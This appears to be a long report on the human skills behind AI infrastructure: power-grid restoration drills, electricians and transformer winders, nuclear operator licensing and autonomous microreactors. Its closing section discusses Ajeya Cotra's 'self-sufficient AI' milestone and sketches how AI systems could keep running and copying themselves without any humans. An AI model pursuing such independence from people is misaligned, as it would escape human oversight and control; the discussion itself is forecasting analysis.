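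On May 13 and 14, 2026, about 250 people a day took part in a simulated blackout of PJM's entire area. The simulation included complications that the companies had suggested. Thomas (2026) reports in *2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary* that communication was again good, and counts the use of alternative cranking paths as a success. A few companies had trouble with their simulators, and some plans needed minor updates. PJM scheduled the fall 2026 drills for dates between October 5 and November 7.

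Participants rated both sets of drills 4.3 out of 5, but the debriefs don't measure how well the teams did. PJM could find out more by recording how long each team took to restore power, how often the frequency left the permitted range, and how well the same people did six months later.

The plans behind the drills are also optimistic. PJM assumes that the blackout happens in normal weather and during working hours, does little damage to equipment, and leaves phone and data links working. Its sample drill starts with an ice storm, but drills are usually held in May, when it is easy to neglect the cold. In February 2021, Texas came within minutes of losing its whole grid in freezing weather, and the cold also disabled many of the generators it was counting on for a black start.

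FERC and NERC staff have reviewed black start several times. In their 2018 review, they encouraged utilities to test the path as well as the generator, by sending power down the lines to the next plant. Utilities that had done this found problems in their plans. The failed starts and tripping lines in Spain and Portugal support that advice, since a generator can do little to restore the grid if its line keeps disconnecting.

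Their latest review, from November 2025, recommends simulator training on restoration in extreme cold. Thomas suggests keeping the drill on its usual dates but using spring and winter conditions in alternate years. This would cost almost nothing, but operators would practise winter restoration only every other spring. It also wouldn't show whether crews can reach a frozen substation.

### When the grid and the computers need each other

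People restarting a grid need to talk to one another, and PJM considers voice the most critical form of communication. But phone networks also need electricity. In the Iberian blackout, phone connections and internet access failed across the peninsula, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*.

PJM requires its control centers to be able to run for 24 hours without the grid, and keeps a satellite phone system. Major substations and outside phone companies need only eight hours of backup power, about half the time Spain took to restore its transmission grid. Many substations get power back early, but the batteries at the last ones could run out before power returns. Some breakers stop working even sooner, because the gas inside them can get too cold within one to six hours without heating. Crews would then have to bring a portable generator.

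An AI assistant that ran in the cloud would add to these dependencies, because the control center would need its own power, a working internet connection and a running data center to use it. Kroposki says current security rules don't allow cloud services in this role, and the laboratory is designing eGridGPT to run on the utility's own computers or even a laptop. The rules are meant to keep out hackers, but they also help operators use the tool in a blackout.

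Data centers are difficult to supply from a grid that is still restarting. By the droop formula, connecting a 100 MW data center to the 200 MW island in one step would lower the frequency by 1.5 Hz, to 58.5 Hz, low enough for relays to start disconnecting other customers. Even a site that was already connected could cause trouble, because a 30 MW power swing during AI training would move the island's frequency by 0.45 Hz. Operators would therefore have good reason to leave AI sites on their own generators until the grid was much larger. That choice would be harder if the AI tools they needed for the restoration ran at those sites.

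Large computing loads can upset a healthy grid as well. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Data centers switched about 1,500 MW of load to backup power almost at once. Some of their equipment counts the dips, moves to backup after three within a minute, and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. Grid frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. On a small electrical island, losing that much load could make the generators speed up until they shut off automatically.

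In May 2026, NERC issued an alert about large computing loads. Its standards have mainly covered companies that generate power or run the grid, so grid operators still depend on data center owners to tell them when data center equipment will disconnect and how it will come back. In a black start, operators would need this information before connecting a data center, and the data center's own staff would have to be on site to keep its power use low while the grid recovered.

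## Electricians, line workers and transformer builders

The crews who close breakers by hand after a blackout come from trades that mostly install and repair equipment. Electricians wire data centers, line workers connect them to the grid, and factory workers wind the transformers that data centers and the grid both need. AI has taken over much less of this work than of chip design or cooling control, so few of these workers are losing practice because of software. The trades could still shrink if too few people trained for them, and the loss would take years to show.

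### What the trades do for a new data center

Line workers set the poles or towers and string the wires that carry power to the site's substation. From there, electricians run cables to the switchgear, the batteries, the backup generators and finally the server halls. To connect a high-voltage cable to equipment, the electrician cuts back each layer of the cable to an exact length and fits an insulating cover over the end. This takes particular care, because a nick or a speck of dirt under the cover can grow into a fault months later. Before the site opens, electricians test the insulation and cut off the outside supply to check that the batteries and generators take over.

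Electrical work accounts for 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget, according to a union estimate in TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. The estimate presumably includes equipment, so labor's share would be smaller.

Electrical work is hard to automate partly because every site is different. Electricians work in cramped spaces, at heights and outdoors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in *Electricians* that wiring a new building is often simpler than maintaining an old one, because the wires in old buildings are harder to reach. A robot that could wire a new server hall might be unable to find a fault behind a wall.

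Line workers also work on live wires, because utilities often keep a line on during repairs so customers don't lose power. The worker goes up in an insulated bucket, covers the nearby wires and handles the live one with insulated gloves or tools. Poles differ in age and fittings, and wind moves the wires and the bucket. Because a mistake can kill someone, utilities are cautious about new machines but also have a good reason to want robots.

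### Numbers, pay and delays

These are the official US figures. Those for line workers come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*:

| | Electricians | Line workers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 821,000 (2025) | 127,400 (2024) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $95,320 |
| Expected openings a year | 72,700 | 10,700 |
| Time to qualify | 4–5 years | 3–4 years |

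Only about 7,600 of the electrician openings each year are due to growth. The other 65,000 or so, equal to about 8% of the trade, come from people retiring or moving to other occupations. TechSpot's much lower figure of 20,000 electricians leaving each year may count mainly retirements.

TechSpot also reports that one electrician in three is between 50 and 70, as evidence that the trade is aging. But a third of workers would be over 50 in any trade with equal numbers at every age from 20 to 65. The figure would be worrying only if there were unusually few young electricians, and it doesn't include their numbers.

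The trade association Independent Electrical Contractors says the industry needs 80,000 "net new" electricians a year, more than ten times the growth the government expects. The association probably means all job openings, not just newly created jobs. It has nearly 22,000 apprentices and wants fewer restrictions on non-union training, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.

In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81% of firms with openings for electricians had difficulty filling them, the highest share for any trade. Shortages of workers of all kinds had delayed projects at 42% of firms, down from 45% a year earlier, so the problem may be easing slightly. Slow deliveries of electrical equipment had delayed projects at 29% of firms.

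Data centers make hiring harder for other builders. Near the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle and OpenAI are building an AI campus, homes are taking up to two months longer to finish. One local electrical contractor told The Texas Tribune that he can pay about $20 an hour, while data center jobs pay $35 plus overtime and living expenses. According to Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*, another electrician told CNBC that data centers pay at least three times what he can offer.

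Abilene is an extreme case. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports that the hiring platform Skillit puts the national pay premium at about 32%. That is still enough to persuade many electricians to move. But an electrician who leaves a house builder for a data center doesn't add to the total number of electricians, which grows only when new people qualify.

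### The arithmetic of a trade

Suppose a trade has 100,000 workers and 4% of them leave each year. If an apprenticeship takes four years and 40% of apprentices finish, replacing the 4,000 workers who leave each year takes 4,000 / 0.4 = 10,000 new apprentices a year, starting four years ahead.

Now suppose employers stop taking apprentices. Those already in training keep qualifying, so the workforce stays at 100,000 for four years. After that, nobody replaces the leavers, and the number of workers in year *t* is

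100,000 × 0.96^(*t*−4)

That leaves about 78,000 workers in year ten. If employers start hiring apprentices again that year, the first will qualify in year 14, when the trade will be down to about 66,000. At the old intake of 10,000 a year, closing half the gap would take another 17 years. Doubling the intake would close the whole gap in about seven years, but then 66,000 workers would have to train 20,000 beginners a year.

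The result depends heavily on how many people leave. The first and last rows use rates close to TechSpot's figure and the official one:

| Workers leaving each year | Apprentices needed each year | Workers left in year 10 | Workers left in year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 6,000 | 86,000 | 78,000 |
| 4% | 10,000 | 78,000 | 66,000 |
| 8% | 20,000 | 61,000 | 43,000 |

In all three cases, the number of workers still looks healthy in year four, even though no apprentices are left. A government or company that tracked only the size of the workforce would notice the problem too late, so the number of new apprentices is a much better warning sign.

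The 40% completion rate roughly matches the data, though it may be too low. *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* reports that 24.8% of the apprentices in its sample had finished, 40.1% had cancelled and 35.0% were still training. Among those who had finished or cancelled, 38% had finished. But *Apprenticeship*, a study of the building trades, reports that most people who cancel do so in the first year or two. This lowers the 38% figure, because recent starters have had time to drop out but not to finish. If everyone still in training finished, the rate would be 60%. These figures cover construction apprentices in general, so the rate for electricians may be higher or lower.

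Apprentices outside unions had 1.77 times the odds of cancelling. Older figures show a similar gap. GAO's *Registered Apprenticeship Programs* (2005), from the US Congress's audit office, found that 47% of apprentices finished in programs run jointly by unions and employers, compared with 30% in programs run by employers alone. Some of the gap may reflect who gets into union programs. Even so, keeping apprentices looks cheaper than finding more of them. Raising completion from 40% to 60% would cut the required intake by a third.

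### Winding a large transformer

A transformer changes voltage using two coils wound around a steel core. The coil with more turns has the higher voltage, so a transformer that steps 138,000 volts down to 13,800 needs ten times as many turns in one coil as in the other. Each turn needs insulation from its neighbors, and a single damaged spot can short out part of the coil and destroy it.

A large transformer can contain nine miles of copper or more, according to WYSO's *The crafters powering the AI boom* (2026). One common design is a stack of flat spirals made from one unbroken conductor. The first spiral runs from the inside out, which leaves the copper at the outer edge. The next has to run from the outside in, but a winder can't wind inward with nothing underneath to support the copper. So the winder makes the second spiral from the inside out as well, then flips it over by hand to reverse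 the order of its turns. A computer counts the turns, but people still flip the spirals. The manufacturer Virginia Transformer says this process needs extremely skilled and experienced winders.

Production of small transformers is easier to automate than production of large ones. ABB Review (2001), the manufacturer's own journal, reported that a plant in Athens, Georgia, used machines to wind coils and cut labor costs by half. Customers ordered through an online configurator, which suits products that vary within a standard range. Engineers often design a large transformer for one site, so a robot would rarely repeat the same job.

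A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat this steel repeatedly until its crystals line up, which reduces the energy the core wastes as heat. Only a few companies can make the best grades, and Cleveland-Cliffs has long been the only producer in the United States. American transformer makers depend heavily on imported steel, so they can't expand just by hiring more people to wind coils.

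### Waiting for delivery

In mid-2025, buyers in the US waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for one that connects a power station to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. By May 2026, waits for the largest units were as long as four years, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). The four-year figure is an upper limit, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 averages.

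The delays partly result from a decade of flat demand, when manufacturers left factories idle and closed some. pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) quotes a BloombergNEF analyst who says the time needed to train new engineers also limits how fast production can grow. Hitachi Energy, one of the largest makers, says some specialized factory machinery takes two to four years to arrive.

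Prices for large power transformers rose 77% between 2019 and 2025, which would be hard to explain without a real shortage. Some equipment brokers deny there is one and blame the way utilities buy. They have a point, because developers now pay for factory slots before choosing a site, which makes the queue look longer than actual need.

Manufacturers have responded with new factories. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on one in South Boston, Virginia, due to open in 2028. It will add about 825 jobs to a site that employs about 850, according to Electrek's *The US's largest transformer factory is coming for the AI power boom*. About half the staff will then be new, so the experienced half will have to train the newcomers while filling a backlog of orders.

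Some buyers refurbish old transformers while they wait for new ones. Refurbishment is the closest thing to a manual fallback when a transformer fails, because a workshop that can rewind a coil may return the unit to service long before a replacement would arrive.

### Robots and factory-built electrical rooms

Robots already do some work on live lines. American crews use remote-controlled arms on trucks to hold live wires out of the way while people replace a pole or an insulator. Chinese utilities have used robots for several years to attach branch wires to live local lines. In 2024 the railway company JR West began using a two-armed robot on a crane truck to maintain overhead lines in Japan. An operator wearing goggles steers it from the cab.

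People still choose each job, bring the truck and take over if something goes wrong. The robots are best at planned work on a standard pole, and much less useful after a storm, when the pole may be lying across a road. They could also help preserve line workers' skills, because someone who steers an arm from the ground can work to an older age. But someone who learned only to steer the arm might not be able to do the job from a bucket.

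Solar farms suit robots better because they have thousands of identical panels in long rows. The American power company AES has used its Maximo robot to lift panels into place at commercial sites. Crews still wire the panels together, so electricians keep most of the skilled work.

Prefabrication probably affects data center electricians more than robots do. A factory builds an electrical room on a steel frame, installs the switchgear, batteries and controls, tests it and ships it by truck. Electricians on site then connect the cables at each end. EC&M's *Opportunities and Obstacles in the AI Data Center Market* lists off-site manufacturing among the industry's responses to the labor shortage. Factory workers can learn one part of the job quickly because they repeat it indoors all day, so a company needs fewer fully trained electricians. The drawback is that when a breaker later fails, the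 technicians at the site have never seen the inside of the room they have to repair.

Contractors expect AI to affect their office work most. When the Associated General Contractors of America asked firms where AI would have the greatest effect on their business, the top answers were estimating and bidding (67%), reviewing documents and contracts (66%) and scheduling (62%). This suggests that few contractors count on AI to replace the people who pull cables.

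### Whether the boom rebuilds the skills

Kulveit and colleagues worried that young people would avoid a trade if they expected AI to take it over. AI is currently making electrical work more attractive. The government expects the trade to grow 9% by 2035, partly because of data centers. Over half of contractors raised hourly pay by more than they had the year before, and a quarter started or expanded training on their sites. Meta and a builders' association are setting up a $115 million academy that will pay trainees to learn on data center projects. Electricians can ask for more money, and a crew that walks off a half-built site can delay the opening of an expensive data center.

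But most of these jobs end when the building is finished, so the trade's bargaining power over a data center's owner falls once it opens. Larger projects may employ up to 4,000 people at the peak, according to the consultancy magazine ThinkSet, which also cites a projection of 4.7 million temporary jobs from nearly 3,000 new data centers. That is about 1,600 jobs per site, and the projection probably counts many people more than once as they move between sites.

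The end of these temporary jobs affects electricians' income more than their skills, because they can use their training in nearly every building. The bigger risk to skills is that apprentices on new construction learn to install equipment but miss the maintenance work that would teach them to find out why it has stopped. On a very large site, an apprentice could spend months doing little but pulling cable. Employers could fix this by rotating apprentices through older buildings, but they have little reason to while data center owners are paying extra for speed.

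A sudden end to the boom would do more damage. During the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, many construction apprentices cancelled their training or took longer to finish it. Some American voters backed limits on data centers in the 2026 midterm elections, and the governor-elect of Texas wants to pause new approvals, so a slowdown is possible even if demand for AI stays strong. Utilities could take on some of the apprentices who lose their places, as there is plenty of other work. More than half of US distribution transformers, roughly 40 million of them, are already past their expected service life.

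## Licensed operators and autonomous nuclear reactors

In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or trainees they supervise, may work a reactor's controls, and licensed operators must keep practising to stay on the job. By contrast, no law requires a data center owner to give apprentice electricians broad training. Technology companies are now buying power from reactors to run AI, and some new reactor designs would need far fewer operators, or none on site.

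### What reactor operators do

When a reactor is running normally, operators mostly monitor it. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, they keep the power steady by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, and by adjusting the boron dissolved in the cooling water. They also test standby pumps and decide when mechanics may take equipment out of service. Starting the reactor takes more skill because they have to raise the power in small steps and see how the reactor settles after each one.

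In an emergency the control rods drop in and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive atoms left in the fuel keep producing heat. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a share of full power, is

*P*/*P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2]

where *t* is the number of seconds since the shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. After a year at full power, it gives:

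| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Large reactor (3,000 MW of heat) | Microreactor (3 MW of heat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 120 MW | 120 kW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 32 kW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 14 kW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW | 8 kW |

An hour after shutdown, the large reactor could still boil away about 14 kilograms of water a second, so people or equipment must keep supplying water. Ten seconds after shutdown, the microreactor gives off about as much heat as one rack of AI accelerators, and air flowing past the outside of its vessel might be enough to remove it.

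### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought it had closed because its indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent.

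Emergency pumps started automatically. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure, raising the water level there. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill up, and no instrument showed them directly how much water covered the fuel. They concluded that the system held too much water and cut the emergency flow. More than two hours passed before a supervisor arriving for the next shift had a backup valve closed. About half the core melted.

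Four licensed people were on duty, as many as the law now requires for a single reactor, so a bigger crew might not have helped. Their training had prepared them badly. The simulator couldn't reproduce this kind of leak, even though a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 and misled the operators there for about 20 minutes.

After the accident, plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the fault. The newest American rules still include the lesson about the light. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires direct indication of whether important relief valves are open or closed.

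### The American rules

In response to the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued a rule in 1983, 10 CFR 50.54(m), that sets the minimum control-room crew for every shift. One running reactor needs two senior operators, who may direct others, and two operators. Two running reactors that share a control room need five people in total. Each post must be filled 168 hours a week, which takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. With four posts to fill, and allowing for training and leave, a one-reactor plant needs at least 20 licensed people.

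Operators are licensed individually under a separate set of rules, 10 CFR Part 55. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, which usually includes a simulator. The simulator must model the systems and consoles of a particular plant's control room and work with that plant's procedures, according to eCFR. The license lasts six years and normally covers one plant. Operators then follow a requalification program that repeats at least every two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year.

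The requalification rule, reproduced on FindLaw, requires operators to carry out maneuvers that include starting the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant. They must practise these two every year, usually on a simulator. Operators must also work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter. Those who don't must spend 40 hours under supervision before they can take charge again.

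Most plants exceed the legal minimum and send each crew for a week of training every five or six weeks. Because accuracy fades within months of training, this schedule should keep reactor operators sharper than grid operators, who drill about twice a year. But it is expensive, and a company under pressure to cut costs could reduce training to the minimum.

The legal minimum may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to "add flexibility" to the licensing of control-room staff. The wider proposal covers existing plants as well as new ones, so it could affect almost every current license holder.

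### How NuScale got a smaller crew

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. The 1983 table covers at most three reactors, and a crew of four for each of 12 reactors would mean 48 people on every shift. NuScale's reactors sit in a pool of water. If the power fails, valves move to their safe positions and circulating water carries decay heat into the pool without pumps or human action.

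NuScale tested crews in demanding scenarios on a simulator, checking whether they finished tasks in time, how heavy the workload felt and whether they understood what the plant was doing. The NRC first accepted six licensed operators for 12 reactors, and in 2021 it accepted three.

With three operators for twelve reactors, NuScale needs a quarter of an operator per reactor, compared with four at a conventional reactor. The difference per megawatt is much smaller. Twelve of NuScale's newer 77 MW reactors would produce 924 MW, so three operators would be 3.2 for every 1,000 MW, while a conventional 1,100 MW reactor with a crew of four has 3.6. NuScale mostly avoided the extra operators that dividing the same output among many reactors would otherwise require.

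### The lighter category in Part 53

NuScale had to show that the old staffing rules shouldn't apply to its plant. Under Part 53, the rules for advanced reactors that the NRC finalized in 2026, companies propose a staffing plan instead of following a fixed table. Part 53 also has lighter requirements for operators at a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", a plant that can get through an accident without human help.

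The developer must show that the plant meets its safety limits without human action. Its safety features must also keep working if people make credible mistakes, by doing the wrong thing or by failing to act. Three Mile Island would have failed this test because its operators could and did turn down the emergency cooling.

The text in eCFR treats the two kinds of operator differently:

| | Plant that relies on human action | Self-reliant plant |
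|---|---|---|
| License | Individual application, renewed every six years | Comes automatically with the job and ends with it |
| First examination | NRC reviews each examination in advance | Company examines under a program the NRC has approved |
| Re-examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the approved program |
| Practice on real controls or a simulator | Required | Required |

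Operators of self-reliant plants still have to train and pass examinations, and those who fail must stop work until they pass a retake. The weak point is that the time between examinations isn't fixed. A company could propose re-examination every four years, and the NRC would have to decide whether that was "appropriate".

Self-reliant plants also need enough staff to monitor the reactor continually, and an operator must be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are. Those provisions don't require the operator to be at the plant. If an emergency calls for breaking a license condition, a senior or generally licensed operator has to approve it, so Part 53 keeps a person in charge of situations the rules didn't foresee.

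### Microreactors without a crew on site

Developers of very small reactors can't afford a conventional crew of licensed operators. A microreactor produces perhaps 1 to 20 MW of electricity. If a licensed operator costs $200,000 a year including benefits, twenty cost $4 million. A 1,100 MW reactor running all year would spread this over 9.6 million megawatt-hours, or about 42 cents per megawatt-hour. A 1 MW reactor would produce 8,760 megawatt-hours, so its operators alone would cost about $457 per megawatt-hour, roughly ten times a typical wholesale price.

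Radiant, a California start-up, is developing Kaleidos, a 1 MW reactor that it wants to monitor remotely. The data center company Equinix agreed in 2025 to buy 20 of them. Westinghouse has designed its eVinci microreactor to run largely by itself. In 2024 the NRC approved a control platform that Westinghouse intends to use for this, but that approval doesn't allow a company to run a reactor without operators. Oklo has proposed licensing operators for its reactor design as a whole, so that the same person could work at several sites.

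The NRC's main response is Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors that it proposed in May 2026. *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants design reactors for remote or autonomous operation, and would adjust staffing to "potential reduced operator roles". One licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine. A reactor would qualify only if it contained at most 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material and an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, about three years of natural background.

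National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, which suggests that it hasn't settled the question. The agency's first major reactor rule under the executive order behind this overhaul came out in autumn 2026. That rule was about reusing data from government test reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, so Part 57, the microreactor framework, was still a proposal at that point.

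Microreactors are still at an early stage. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that as of November 23 the NRC had not yet licensed the Tennessee site where Radiant wants to receive and prepare fuel. Radiant would need separate licenses to fuel and test reactors there. No commercial microreactor was running anywhere in mid-2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era*.

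### Reactors for data centers

The largest deals to power data centers involve conventional plants or reactors much bigger than Radiant's:

| Buyer | Plant | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane, Pennsylvania (restart, 835 MW) | 20 years of power, signed in 2024 |
| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa (restart, 615 MW) | 25 years of power, signed in 2025 |
| Google | New Kairos Power reactors | Up to 500 MW by 2035 |
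| Amazon | New X-energy reactors in Washington state | Four 80 MW reactors, with room for 12 |
| Meta | Existing Vistra plants, new Oklo and TerraPower reactors | Up to 6.6 GW by 2035, announced in January 2026 |

Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019 for financial reasons. It is next to Unit 2, the reactor that partially melted down in 1979. Davis-Besse, where a relief valve stuck open in 1977, is one of the Vistra plants in Meta's nuclear power deal.

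The restarts test how well operating skill survives a closure. Once a reactor closes permanently and its fuel is removed, the owner no longer needs licensed operators, and their licenses lapse. Constellation, which owns Crane, rehired former employees, recruited new ones and brought the plant's control-room simulator back into use to train them. Training a new operator usually takes 18 months to two years, so Constellation had to start classes well before the reactor would be ready.

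The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in 2022. Its owner, Holtec, kept some of the staff to look after the plant and its fuel, and trained returning operators on its simulator. In August 2025 the NRC let the plant go back to operating status. The equipment had aged worse than expected. Inspectors found corrosion damage in far more steam generator tubes than usual, and Holtec had to repair them. Holtec arranged to sell the plant's power to rural electric cooperatives, although Palisades is often mentioned with the data center deals.

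Both companies could still find people who knew their plant, and both had a simulator. A country that tried this 20 years after its last reactor closed would not have the staff and probably would not have a working simulator. Newly designed plants have no former employees to call back, so their first operators have to learn mostly on simulators, as Part 53 allows.

The lighter category won't automatically apply to the new reactors in these deals, because X-energy, Kairos and TerraPower have all applied under the older Part 50. Applicants under that rule need exemptions to have smaller crews, as the law firm K&L Gates explains on Mondaq.

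### How much practice a self-cooling reactor needs

People who favor small crews argue that operators of a plant that cools itself have nothing urgent to do, so extra ones add cost without adding safety. The accident at Three Mile Island supports their argument, because the emergency pumps started on their own and the core would probably have survived if the operators had left them alone. A design that people can't override by mistake would remove that danger. Small crews could also save lives indirectly if they made nuclear power cheaper and it replaced coal.

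This is convincing for the first hours of an accident. But even with passive cooling, someone has to repair a broken pump, find out why the reactor shut down and decide whether it is safe to restart. A data center that depends on the reactor would need people with those skills to get its computers running again. Radiant plans to take its reactors back to the factory for refueling after about five years, which would remove that job from the site. Repair and restart would remain, unless the owner kept a spare reactor.

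Operator licensing forces people to practise a skill even when nothing goes wrong. Such laws are rare in the AI stack, and it would be a loss if designers removed the operators. Licensing mainly protects the ability to understand a reactor from its instruments, the diagnostic skill that fades fastest when software does the work. It doesn't cover the skills of mechanics and electricians, which matter more for repair.

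Running a fleet of reactors from one room could give operators more practice handling unexpected shutdowns. If each reactor has one every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew at a single-reactor plant would face one about every ten years. Five crews watching 20 reactors would each face about two a year. But one software fault or cyberattack could stop all 20 reactors at once, and a small crew would have to send technicians to 20 places. If the fault or attack also cut the communication link, the operators couldn't monitor the reactors.

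Britain offers some evidence that reactor operators don't need individual government licenses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses sites, and each site's owner decides who is qualified to control the reactor. The regulator checks those arrangements and can have an unfit person removed. British power reactors have run this way for decades without an accident like Three Mile Island, so Part 53's lighter category isn't inherently reckless.

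But such a system depends on inspectors who can tell a good training program from a poor one. The NRC has been losing staff, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. He expected interns and fellows to replace them. Under Part 53 and the proposed Part 57, those newcomers would have to judge how much practice is enough for operators of reactors that nobody has run before.

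## How many people AI still needs

A microreactor without a crew on site would still depend on the people who refuel it, repair it and build its replacement. Every other part of the AI stack depends on people too. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about how long this dependence will last.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that she considers more concrete than "artificial general intelligence". Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with its supporting chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

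The AIs would first have to keep their existing equipment running. For a while they could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and build power stations. To keep growing after that, they would need new science to find substitutes for the materials and energy sources that ran short.

AIs could find it much easier to survive than to grow. Even if 3% of chips failed each year, many would still work after two decades, so the AIs could go a long time without a fab if robots kept the power and cooling on. They could also shrink to a few chips, which could run on solar panels and batteries without a grid, and an abandoned data center would hold thousands of spares. Such a population wouldn't meet Cotra's definition unless it eventually learned to make chips, but it might have decades to learn.

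The milestone depends on what companies install as well as on what AI can do. If people died while they were still maintaining the power stations, an AI that knew how to do the job might have no robots there to do it with. Cotra counts this as an advantage of her definition, because she expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. So far, chip designers have taken up AI agents quickly, but fewer than a third of data center operators say they would let even a well-trained AI control equipment.

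Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, which means by early 2036.

### Why Lee expects it to take 50 years

In his exchange with Cotra, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median guess is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee reasons from a robot that already works, Starship's sidewalk delivery robot. Six years earlier, he had written that these robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon, although they needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs and human labor used up the thin profits, and he expects the same with humanoid robots. A prototype that needs a repair every few days is very far from a human body that works for decades. Even after a good prototype exists, he expects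 it to take 10 to 20 years to build the 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots that could replace people.

Experience with delivery robots may not apply well to fabs, where a stopped machine costs far more than a late delivery. Lee wonders whether replacing a fab's staff would make it run much faster, since most of them are there to fix machines. Cotra answers that the main benefit would be building more fabs, because TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects. TSMC's trouble finding installers in Arizona supports her point.

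Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the supply chain has thousands of inputs, and that the companies making them have less reason to automate than TSMC does. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work at these suppliers, so her forecast depends more on those robots than on progress inside fabs.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding robots back, while Lee thinks their bodies are at least as big a problem. Remote control can separate the two problems, because when a person steers the robot, any remaining limits come from its body.

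The evidence is mixed on whether humanoid robots' bodies are good enough for physical work. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that Tesla's humanoids served drinks at a 2024 event, apparently with people steering them. Their bodies were good enough for bartending, but their software wasn't. But when researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University steered a humanoid remotely in 2025, its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, now works for five to 15 minutes before it needs a ten-minute rest.

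Robot software has improved quickly. The start-up Physical Intelligence taught robots ten tasks from a list of 15 that would mostly be easy for a child, such as making a peanut butter sandwich. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. By August 2026 two other start-ups, Generalist and Skild AI, said their models could learn a new task from a single demonstration. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, a reprint from The Economist, reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robotics, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. Long jobs are still a problem. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own actions, but rebuilding a pump takes hours.

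According to the same article, the best robot hands now match or beat human hands for dexterity, but not for sensitivity. People can find a single grain of sand by touch. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* says a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and that companies can fit thousands into a robot fingertip but can't make them survive heavy use. Touch matters in repair work, where a mechanic may turn a shaft by hand to feel whether a bearing is rough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the field lacks the sensors to record the data that robots would need to learn such skills. A robot might instead find bad bearings with a vibration sensor, so the lack of touch is a smaller problem for diagnosis than for fitting a delicate part.

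### The last 1%

Lee expects companies to pair specialized robots with people. The robots would do 95% to 99% of each job, and a person would bring the parts, unload the truck or fix the robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over much of what is left.

If *N* people support the stack today, its output grows by a factor *g* and robots take over a share *a* of the work, the number of people it needs is

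*N* × *g* × (1 − *a*)

Automating 95% of the work done by 20 million people would leave 1 million, and automating 99% would leave 200,000. If the stack also grew tenfold, those figures would be 10 million and 2 million.

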